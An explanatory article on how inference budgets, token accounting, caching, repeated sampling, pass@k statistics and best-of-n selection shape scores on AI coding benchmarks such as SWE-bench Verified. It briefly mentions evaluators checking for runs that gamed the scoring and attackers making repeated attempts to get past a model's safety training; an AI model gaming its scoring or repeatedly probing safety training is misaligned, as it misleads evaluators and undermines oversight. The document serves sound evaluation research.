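# Inference budgets and sampling strategies in evaluations of AI coding ability

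## What does a coding evaluation measure, and where does inference spending enter?

A coding evaluation gives an AI model a set of programming tasks and counts how many it solves. In most current evaluations, the model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps before submitting a result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes its 500 tasks from real issues reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that the model carries out on the command line.

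The resulting percentage depends on both the model and how much inference compute the tester allows. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model on a task. Testers usually measure it in dollars or in tokens, the fragments of text (about four characters each in English) that a model reads and writes.

Inference budgets matter because companies and governments use coding scores to judge how close AI is to automating AI research, much of which consists of writing and debugging code. METR, an independent testing group, gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI in its running set of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A low score in such an assessment could mean that the model can't do the tasks or that it ran out of budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger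 budgets raise scores, so a test with a small budget can miss an ability that the model would show with a larger one.

### From repository to score

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a Terminal-Bench task to a timed exam. The task has a written instruction, an environment (a packaged computer system with the necessary files and software), a reference solution, test code, and limits on processing power, memory and time. SWE-bench tasks have much the same parts. The agent gets the instruction and the environment, but while it works it can't see the tests that decide the official score, which are called hidden tests.

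One SWE-bench task concerns a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays. When a user stacks two dimensions of a dataset, a coordinate stored as 32-bit integers silently changes to a wider type. The agent receives a description of the problem and a snapshot of the xarray repository from before the fix.

The model then works through a scaffold (some papers say "harness"), the software that gives it tools, returns their results and controls when a run ends. *How the agent loop works*, the AI developer Anthropic's guide to its own scaffold, describes the cycle. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as "search the code for this function". The scaffold executes the request and returns the output, and the model replies again. Each cycle is a turn, and the loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.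 On the xarray task, the model might search for the code that handles stacking, reproduce the bug with a short script, change a few lines in one file and rerun the project's existing tests.

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) uses a scoring setup typical for SWE-bench. The evaluator extracts the agent's final patch and runs the benchmark's unit tests on the patched repository. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, so a partial fix gets no credit. Averaging the results over all tasks gives pass@1, the probability that a single run solves a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs solves it.

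### The limits an evaluator sets

Without limits, an agent that gets stuck could keep using compute indefinitely. *Setting Limits*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes most of the controls in the table below. It is part of the manual for Inspect, the institute's testing framework. The model's developer provides the effort settings, and the number of attempts is part of the experiment's design.

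| Limit | What it restricts | What happens when the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | All tokens in a run, or output tokens only | The run ends |
| Turns | Calls to the model | The run ends |
| Wall-clock time | Time since the start, including waits for busy servers | The run ends |
| Working time | Clock time minus such waits | The run ends |
| Dollars | Token use multiplied by list prices | The run ends |
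| Effort per call | How much the model reasons before each action | The run continues, with less reasoning at each step |
| Attempts | Independent runs per task | No new run starts, and the tester must turn several results into one score |

Evaluators differ in how they treat interrupted runs. Inspect scores the work as it stands, and UK AISI warns that it is nearly always marked "incorrect". *Timeout Cascades* stops runs after two hours and counts them as unresolved. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, records a timeout even when the agent has already saved a submission file. Anthropic's scaffold returns an error label instead of a final answer, along with a session number that lets the user resume the work under a higher limit.

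Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout at the default time allowance, with the share ranging from 18% to 68% depending on the scaffold. Some of those runs would have failed anyway. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) gives clearer evidence that limits can change results. Smékal ran the model Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench tasks, including the xarray one, with prompts of varying detail. An initial cap of 60 turns cut off 112 runs, and 108 of them completed successfully when rerun with a cap of 120. Runs with sparse prompts take more turns, so the initial cap stopped them more often and would have distorted the comparison between prompts.

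A tester with ten million tokens for a task can use them all in one long run (serial spending) or divide them among ten runs of a million each (parallel spending). In a long run, the agent can learn from its earlier mistakes. Parallel runs share no information, so a bad early guess spoils only one of them, but the agent has to learn the codebase again in each run.

### Counting tokens

The scaffold normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Suppose each turn adds d tokens, made up of the model's own text and the output of the commands it requested. The model then reads d tokens on the first turn, 2d on the second, and T·d on turn T. Over T turns the input comes to

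d + 2d + … + T·d = d·T(T+1)/2.

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model processes the whole conversation again every turn, 100 turns require processing 2,000 × 5,050, or about 10.1 million, tokens, even though the final conversation is only 200,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total.

A token budget therefore means little until the tester says which tokens it covers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering-simulation code, limited each run to two million input and output tokens combined, two hours and 200 steps. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, 500 of them written by the model, and the model processes the whole conversation again each turn. The token limit would then end the run after 44 turns, before it reached the 200-step limit. If the token limit covered only output, it would allow 4,000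 turns, so the run would reach the step limit first. Inspect counts all tokens by default, but testers can choose to count only output (including reasoning) or apply a weighted formula, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output.

Prompt caching changes the bill without changing the token count. The provider stores the work of processing text that the model has already read, then charges less when the same text comes back. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost the following per million tokens in October 2026: $4 for ordinary input, $20 for output, $5 to write text into a five-minute cache and $0.20 to read it from there. The cost of a turn is the number of tokens of each type times its rate, added up:

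cost = (uncached input × input rate) + (cache writes × write rate) + (cache reads × read rate) + (output × output rate).

Without caching, the 100-turn run costs $40.40 for input and $1.00 for its 50,000 output tokens, or $41.40 in total. With caching, writing the 200,000 new tokens to the cache once costs $1.00, and rereading the other 9.9 million at the discounted rate costs $1.98. With output, the total is $3.98, less than a tenth of the uncached price. This assumes that the cache never lapses. If the agent waits ten minutes for a test suite, a five-minute cache expires and the scaffold has to write the history again, at additional cost. A one-hour cache would survive the wait, but writing to it costs $8 per million tokens.

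The same arithmetic applies to serial and parallel spending. Ten runs of ten turns contain as many turns in total as one run of 100, but they process only 1.1 million input tokens because no conversation grows long. With caching, the ten runs cost $2.18 and the single run costs $3.98, so a nine-fold reduction in input tokens cuts the cost by less than half.

Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Near that maximum, many scaffolds use compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier turns and the summary replaces them. Suppose this happens once in the example, after turn 50, and shrinks 100,000 tokens to 10,000. Total input falls from 10.1 million to about 5.7 million tokens, including the call that writes the summary. The bill falls only from $3.98 to about $3.35, because most of the tokens removed were cheap cache reads and the summary costs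 money to write. In very long runs, the window limits the input to each turn, so total input eventually grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens per task, relies on this to argue that counting or ignoring cached tokens makes little difference to the shape of its curves.

Compaction can also change what the agent does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries keep what it calls side constraints, instructions about how to carry out a task, such as asking before deleting anything. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints the researchers inserted. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues. A coding agent that forgets a requirement halfway through may well fail a hidden test for it, so the compaction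 method is another setting that can change the score.

### What agents actually spend

The worked example assumes that every turn is the same size, but turns in real runs vary. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, collected the largest public set of measurements of token use in such runs so far. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, four times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agentic task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat. Most of those tokens were input. For Sonnet 4.5, which they examined more closely, cache reads accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars in every phase of the work.

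In Smékal's runs of Kimi K3, by contrast, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. The two results are compatible because the split depends on each provider's prices and on the cache hit rate, which was 96.3% in Smékal's runs. Reasoning effort probably affects the split too, since reasoning counts as output. Moving Kimi K3 from low to maximum effort raised its typical cost per run from $0.12 to $0.56.

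Cost also varies between runs with identical settings. Bai and colleagues saw total tokens differ by as much as 30 times between runs of the same task, but the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal, with fifteen repeats per setting, found that costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 either side of the average. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that spread would make the most expensive of four runs cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, so the two studies roughly agree.

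Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. These results don't show how an agent would perform with a higher limit, because the researchers observed how much each run used rather than assigning budgets, and a run that goes wrong early tends to go on for longer.

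The study gives a stronger reason not to apply one limit to every model. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, so a cap that leaves one model plenty of room may cut another off. The right cap is also hard to work out in advance, because human ratings of difficulty only weakly predicted token use, and the models' own forecasts were poor and usually too low. A trial run helps more. In Smékal's experiment, one 11-cent run cut the typical error in predicting an unfamiliar task's cost from 161% to 36%.

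Setting the budget is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then launch six runs on each task in a larger test set, around 1,000 runs in all, with limits on tokens and time. Afterwards they look for runs that gamed the scoring and check whether the model had enough tokens. The token check is difficult because a run that stops at its limit doesn't directly show how the model would have done with another million tokens.

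## How do pass@1 and pass@k differ, and what does each tell us?

When METR runs an agent six times on one task, the agent may succeed twice. A tester can report such results as pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds, or as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Both are averaged over the benchmark's tasks.

Suppose one run solves a particular task with probability p. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

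pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.3, two runs produce at least one success 51% of the time, and five runs 83% of the time. In practice nobody knows p, so the tester has to estimate pass@k from a count of successes.

### Estimating pass@k

Running the agent k times on each task and counting the tasks with at least one success gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, because a task with one success in five counts the same as a task with five. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) popularised a better method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They generated 200 solutions to each problem and used them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

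Suppose n runs produce c successes, and imagine picking k of those n runs at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible selections, C(n−c, k) contain only failures. The share of selections with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

This estimator is unbiased, which means that it would give the true pass@k on average if the tester repeated the whole evaluation many times. This is because any k runs chosen without looking at the results are independent, so they include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over every possible selection of k runs doesn't change that expected value.

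If three of ten runs succeed, pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five runs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. An easy mistake is to put the observed success rate straight into the first formula, which gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

The two answers differ because the shortcut can pick the same failed run more than once, so each of the five picks has a 7/10 chance of being a failure. In the estimator, each failure picked leaves one fewer to pick from, so the chance of five failures is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083.

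The shortcut would be exact if the tester knew p, but the tester has only an estimate from ten runs. If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, but ten runs might well produce one success or five. On average over many sets of ten runs, the shortcut gives 0.760 and the estimator gives 0.832. The shortcut is too low because pass@5 rises more slowly as p increases, so an unlucky count lowers the answer by more than a lucky count raises it.

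The estimator needs at least k runs, so a tester who wants pass@100 from ten runs has to extrapolate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem. If every run fails, the estimate is zero for every k, but the true probability may still be above zero, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

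*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) warns against another shortcut, putting a benchmark's average pass@1 into the formula. This instead overestimates pass@k whenever some tasks are harder than others, and the error can be very large.

### Equal pass@1, different pass@k

The table shows four imaginary agents. Its last column gives a stricter measure, the probability that all k runs succeed.

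| Success probability on each task | pass@1 | pass@10 | All 10 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every task | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 1 on 30% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 on every task | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 on a third, 0.5 on a third, 0 on a third | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first two agents have the same pass@1, but with ten attempts per problem, the first solves nearly every problem and the second solves no more than it did with one.

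Real agents fall in between. METR estimates that GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved that last group half the time on average, its overall success rate would be 50%, as in the table's bottom row. Extra attempts could then raise the score by about 17 percentage points at most.

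That ceiling may be too low, because "never" here means zero successes in about six runs. Some of the "never" tasks may be ones that GPT-5 solves one time in ten. Such a task has a 53% chance of six failures in a row, but GPT-5 would almost certainly solve it at least once in 50 runs. Similarly, GPT-5 may fail some of the "always" tasks one time in ten.

Other benchmarks also show large differences between tasks. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 242 tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model and scaffold three times on each task, and the best had a pass@1 of 39.3%. A combination both passed and failed the same task in only 22.8% of cases. An agent with a 39.3% chance of passing every task would have such mixed results on 72% of tasks, and an agent with a 20% chance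 would have them on 48%. Most tasks were therefore either well within an agent's reach or well outside it.

### Which measure suits which use

If a company lets an agent fix bugs overnight and ships the results unchecked, pass@1 is the share of fixes it should expect to work. If the agent has to do the same job every night and one failure would do serious damage, the company also needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time.

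Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the all-k-succeed measure for this kind of work. They write it pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k". If c of n runs succeed, they estimate it as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in ten runs, the estimate for k = 2 is 3/45, or 0.067. Their benchmark simulates customer service, and in its retail section gpt-4o solved about 61% of tasks in a single run but only about 25% in all eight runs. If gpt-4o had a 61% chance of solving each task, the eight-run figure would have been 2%, so it must have handled some tasks very reliably.

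Coding agents show similar gaps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2, the strongest model they tested, had a pass@1 of 63.5% with one scaffold. It solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five runs and 49.1% in all five. The gap can be wider on harder tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one in all three.

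Pass@k suits work with a reliable checker, such as a proof checker or a very thorough test suite, because failed attempts cost only money and the user can keep trying until an answer passes. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the unit tests and picks the best of k samples. Without such an oracle, someone has to choose one answer from many, and the result will usually fall short of pass@k.

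Pass@k also suits an actor who needs only one success. An attacker trying to break into a computer system, for example, may need only one exploit to work, and can see whether it did. The same applies to attempts to get past a model's safety training. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyses success rates over many such attempts with the same formula. A low pass@1 is therefore weak evidence of safety when an attacker can easily make many attempts. It's more reassuring when a failed attempt sets off an alarm, because the attacker may not get another try.

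The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. Milletarì and Kundu tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 500 simulated business tasks, before and after further training with reinforcement learning. The training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points in each of the five business areas. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost level. Training probably made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, but enabled it to solve few new ones. The trained version is therefore better for unattended work, but a user with a good checker and cheap runs would gain little from it.

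The best sampling temperature also differs between pass@1 and pass@k. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, so a higher value makes its attempts more varied. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. More variety can raise the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds while lowering the chance that any single attempt does.

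### How pass@k grows with more runs

Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Three years later, in *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied how far the solve rate keeps rising with more samples. They gave several models up to 10,000 independent attempts at problems in mathematics and competitive programming. They also used the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to run an agent 250 times on each task in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of SWE-bench, and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the official tests. The paper calls the share of problems solved "coverage", which for coding tasks is the same as pass@k.

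On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of tasks for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. This comparison favours the DeepSeek model because a task counted as solved if any of the five patches passed the official tests. A user without those tests would have had to work out which patch was correct.

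With repeated attempts, a wrong answer is also more likely to pass a faulty test. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch. If a wrong patch passes one time in twenty, an agent that submits it 250 times will almost certainly get a pass. The effect on their results seems to have been small, since the results were similar without the affected problems.

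Coverage often grew roughly log-linearly, which means that each doubling of the number of attempts added about the same number of points. On SWE-bench Lite, going from one attempt to 250 takes about eight doublings, so each added five points on average. This can't go on forever, since coverage can't exceed 100%. Brown and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that levels off:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b),

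where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite endpoints has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% they measured. It also implies that another 250 attempts would add only about five points. Brown and colleagues note that such fits are less exact than the scaling laws for training, and some of their curves didn't follow the formula closely.

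On any one task, the chance that every run fails shrinks exponentially, since each extra run multiplies it by (1 − p), where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. Across a benchmark, however, the share of tasks still unsolved after k runs often falls only as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b) for some positive b. This was puzzling at first, because an average of exponential declines might be expected to fall rapidly too. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) gave an early explanation, deriving the shape of the curve from a statistical model of memorisation.

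Schaeffer and colleagues found a more general explanation, which is that problems vary in difficulty. Using Brown and colleagues' data on 128 maths problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially as attempts increased. The average fell slowly because a small number of problems had very low success rates. Easy problems are solved within a few attempts, so the ones still unsolved are increasingly hard.

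For example, suppose the tasks in a benchmark have success probabilities p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k runs all fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). On average, about 9% of the tasks remain unsolved after ten runs each, and about 1% after 100. By contrast, the chance that ten runs all fail on a single task with p = 0.5 is about 0.1%.

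Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. The even spread is the case b = 1, and a smaller b means more nearly impossible tasks and slower progress. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) similarly finds that the hardest cases alone set the slope of the curve in a simplified mathematical model. Without enough nearly impossible tasks, failures disappear faster than any power law, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the theorem. If some tasks are impossible for a model, coverage levels off below 100%. Brown and colleagues' weakest models, the Pythia family, didn't solve a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

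Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite runs and estimated the exponent b for the unsolved share at 0.12, compared with 0.34 on HumanEval. With these exponents, halving the unsolved share takes about 320 times as many runs on SWE-bench Lite's real repositories, compared with about eight times as many on HumanEval's short Python problems. The same paper shows that an agent with a fixed total budget solves more tasks if it tries every unsolved task once before retrying any of them.

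More recent results come from stronger models but far fewer runs, so they show pass@k only for small k. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 long tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. A run succeeds only if every step gets full credit. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had a pass@1 of 18.5% and solved 31.9% of the tasks within four attempts. This gain of 13 points is about what DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct got from five attempts in 2024, on much easier tasks. If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5.5, it would have solved 56% within four attempts. All nine models failed every attempt at 38 of the tasks, but four attempts per model are too few to tell whether those tasks are impossible for them or just very hard.

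### Averaging repeated runs

Averaging an agent's scores over five runs estimates pass@1, not pass@5. Extra runs make the estimate less noisy but don't change its expected value. In the Devstral-2 example, the average over ten runs was 63.5%, while pass@5 from the same runs was 76.2%. "Five runs per task" could refer to either measure, so a report has to specify which one it uses. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five runs per task.

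Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 setups ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best and worst scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. A two-point improvement based on one run of each agent may therefore be due to chance.

A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, which should in theory make it repeatable. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can tip the choice between two nearly equally likely tokens, and the runs then drift apart because the model is continuing from different text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change a class in Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched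 the whole directory and solved the task. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, compared two sets of runs with the same model at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail.

A lower temperature can also change the score itself. With one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise and recommends repeated runs instead.

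Miller also gives the basic formula for the uncertainty of a score. With one run on each of n independent tasks and a score of s, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

A score of 60% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 64%. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same score has a standard error of 5.2 points and an interval of about 50% to 70%.

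This uncertainty has two parts: the luck of each run, and the choice of tasks, which are only a sample of all the tasks that the benchmark could have included. Repeated runs reduce only the first. With K runs per task,

standard error = √((V + R/K)/n),

where V is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks and R is the average of p(1 − p). Miller works through the case where those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. On 500 tasks, the standard error is then 2.2 points with one run per task and 1.6 with four, and no number of runs gets it below 1.3. The luck of the runs alone contributes 1.8 points when there is one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured between 0.7 and 1.8 across their setups, which makes sense if many real tasks have probabilities close to 0 or 1, where luck matters less.

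Treating ten runs on each of 500 tasks as results on 5,000 separate tasks understates the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu show this in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling all 400 results as if they came from separate tasks gave 2.5. They also point out that the right error bar depends on what the tester wants to know. More runs can make the uncertainty about the score on these particular tasks as small as the tester likes, but reducing the uncertainty about how the agent would do on similar tasks eventually requires more tasks.

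Comparisons between two agents are easier if both attempt the same tasks, since a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other and much of the variation between tasks cancels out. The luck of the runs remains. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ points, reliably detecting a true difference of d points on a fixed set of tasks takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

runs of the benchmark per agent. Here "reliably" means an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the median σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent and a one-point difference takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs of the whole benchmark means 18,000 runs for each agent.

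## How much of the gain from many attempts survives when one answer must be chosen?

An agent can attempt a bug fix many times, but its user can merge only one patch. In best-of-n, a system generates n candidate patches, a selection rule picks one, and only that patch counts towards the score. The score normally falls between pass@1 and pass@n. In the SWE-bench Verified experiments described below, the best selection rules kept between a quarter and just over half of the gain from pass@1 to pass@n.

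### Choosing one patch

Take the xarray bug again, in which stacking a dataset widens a 32-bit coordinate. A full best-of-n procedure has six steps, though many systems skip one or two:

1. **Sample.** The agent attempts the task n times, say eight, each time in a fresh copy of the repository. The temperature is above zero so that the attempts differ.
2. **Run the existing tests.** The system runs xarray's own test suite on each patch and discards any patch that breaks a test that used to pass. Suppose this removes two of the eight.
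3. **Write new tests.** A model writes a script that stacks a dataset with a 32-bit coordinate and checks the type afterwards. The script should fail on the original code and pass on a good patch. Suppose one more patch fails it, which leaves five.
4. **Group by behaviour.** The system runs the five patches on the same inputs and puts those with identical outputs together. Perhaps three always keep the 32-bit type, while two lose it again when the user unstacks the dataset. If wrong patches tend to be wrong in different ways, the largest group is the most likely to be right.
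5. **Rank.** A scoring model reads the issue and each remaining patch, and sometimes the full record of the run, and estimates the chance that the patch is correct.
6. **Submit.** The system submits the top patch, and the evaluator runs the hidden tests on it.

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) used an early version of this procedure on competitive programming problems. It generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by their outputs on new inputs and submitted up to ten programs, starting with the largest groups. GitHub issues rarely come with example tests, so systems for repairing real code have to rely on the project's existing tests and on tests that a model writes.

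A verifier judges the candidates before one is submitted. It can use only what a real user would have, which rules out the hidden tests. In SWE-bench, some hidden tests fail on the original code and pass on the official fix, so they check that the bug is gone. Others pass both before and after the fix and check that nothing else broke. A developer with an open bug usually has most of the second kind, because they are already in the repository, but the first kind normally arrives with the fix. A selection rule that used the results of both would find a correct patch whenever there was one, and best-of-n would equal pass@n.

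*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates generating patches from choosing among them. The researchers generated and stored eight patches per task with GPT-5.4 nano, then had each selection rule choose from those eight without seeing the hidden-test results. Because every rule had the same candidates, none could benefit from a luckier set. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses sixteen patches per task and reports two reference points alongside each verifier's score: choosing at random, which gives pass@1 on average, and choosing with the hidden tests, which gives pass@16.

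Some published figures don't account for selection. The *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* from Verdent, which sells a coding agent, gives pass@3 alongside pass@1 and presents the difference as the gain from a practical number of retries. A customer would get that gain only by working out which of the three patches to keep.

### The ceiling set by imperfect tests

Suppose a fraction p of an agent's patches for some task is correct. Correct patches always pass the verifier's tests, and wrong ones pass with probability f. Out of a large number of patches, a share p is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong but passes anyway. If the system picks at random from the patches that pass, the chance that its choice is correct is at most

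p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.2/0.28, or 71%. For a finite n, the success rate is this ceiling times the chance that at least one patch passes, which is 1 − 0.72^n here.

| Attempts (n) | pass@n | Chosen patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

After about ten attempts, pass@n keeps rising, but the score for the one chosen answer hardly moves. Better tests help much more than extra attempts. Cutting f, the chance that a wrong answer passes the tests, from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling on that score from 71% to 96%. If the tests never exercise the faulty case, f is 1 and the ceiling is p, the success rate of a single attempt.

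The ceiling is much lower on hard tasks. If only 2% of patches are correct and f is still 0.1, 200 attempts will include a correct patch 98% of the time, but the chosen patch will be correct only 17% of the time, because even a small share of the many wrong patches outnumbers the correct ones.

The formula sets the ceiling too high when tests written by a model fail correct patches, as they sometimes do. If a correct patch passes with probability t, the ceiling becomes tp/(tp + (1 − p)f). With t = 0.5, it falls from 71% to 56%. The formula also assumes that the system can't tell the passing patches apart, so a scoring model that can recognise the better ones may beat the ceiling.

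In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much this matters in practice. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems, with the benchmarks' original tests, known to be thin, as the verifier. They then checked whether passing solutions were correct by running the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions to every HumanEval problem and 50 to every MBPP problem.

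Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning wrong solutions that passed the original tests. One such solution was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Across several model families, the share of passing solutions that were wrong rose almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy fell.

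This limits how far cheap models can close the gap with more attempts. If a strong model is right 75% of the time on its first attempt, a weak model whose passing solutions are right 71% of the time can't match it with any number of attempts. Several of the models Stroebl and colleagues tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if wrong code does harm. They valued a correct solution at 1, no solution at 0, and a false positive at −c. Submitting a passing solution is then worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). If a false positive does four times as much harm as a correct solution does good, that threshold is 80%, so submitting at the 71% in the example would do more harm than good on average. With this ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined,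 even though the attempts themselves were treated as free.

More attempts can make results worse, even when they are free. On any one task, the first passing solution is equally likely to be correct whether it comes on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. But later attempts go mostly to the hard tasks that are still unsolved, where a passing solution is more likely to be a false positive. The effect was strong for Llama 3.1 70B and much weaker for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

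These were short functions with human-written tests, and the systems accepted the first solution that passed. Agents repairing real repositories face harder bugs and have to write some of their own tests, but they can compare candidate solutions.

### Running tests or asking a model

Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, built a system for SWE-bench Verified around many attempts from the start. For each issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ten patches, and with each patch it wrote a test script that tried to reproduce the bug. The ten attempts together had a coverage of 69.8%, while a patch picked at random was correct 45.8% of the time. The researchers then compared four ways of choosing:

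- Running all ten scripts on all ten patches and taking the patch that passed the most scored 53.0%.
- Showing a model all ten patches and asking it to choose scored 52.0%.
- Using the scripts to narrow the field to three and then asking the model scored 55.6%.
- Letting the model write and run further tests to separate those three scored 57.4%.

The model alone was slightly worse than the test scripts at choosing a patch, but it did better than the scripts when it chose from the candidates left after they had removed the weaker ones. Selection was also cheap. The best method cost $132, or 6% of the experiment's total of about $2,292, while generating the patches and their tests took nearly 80%.

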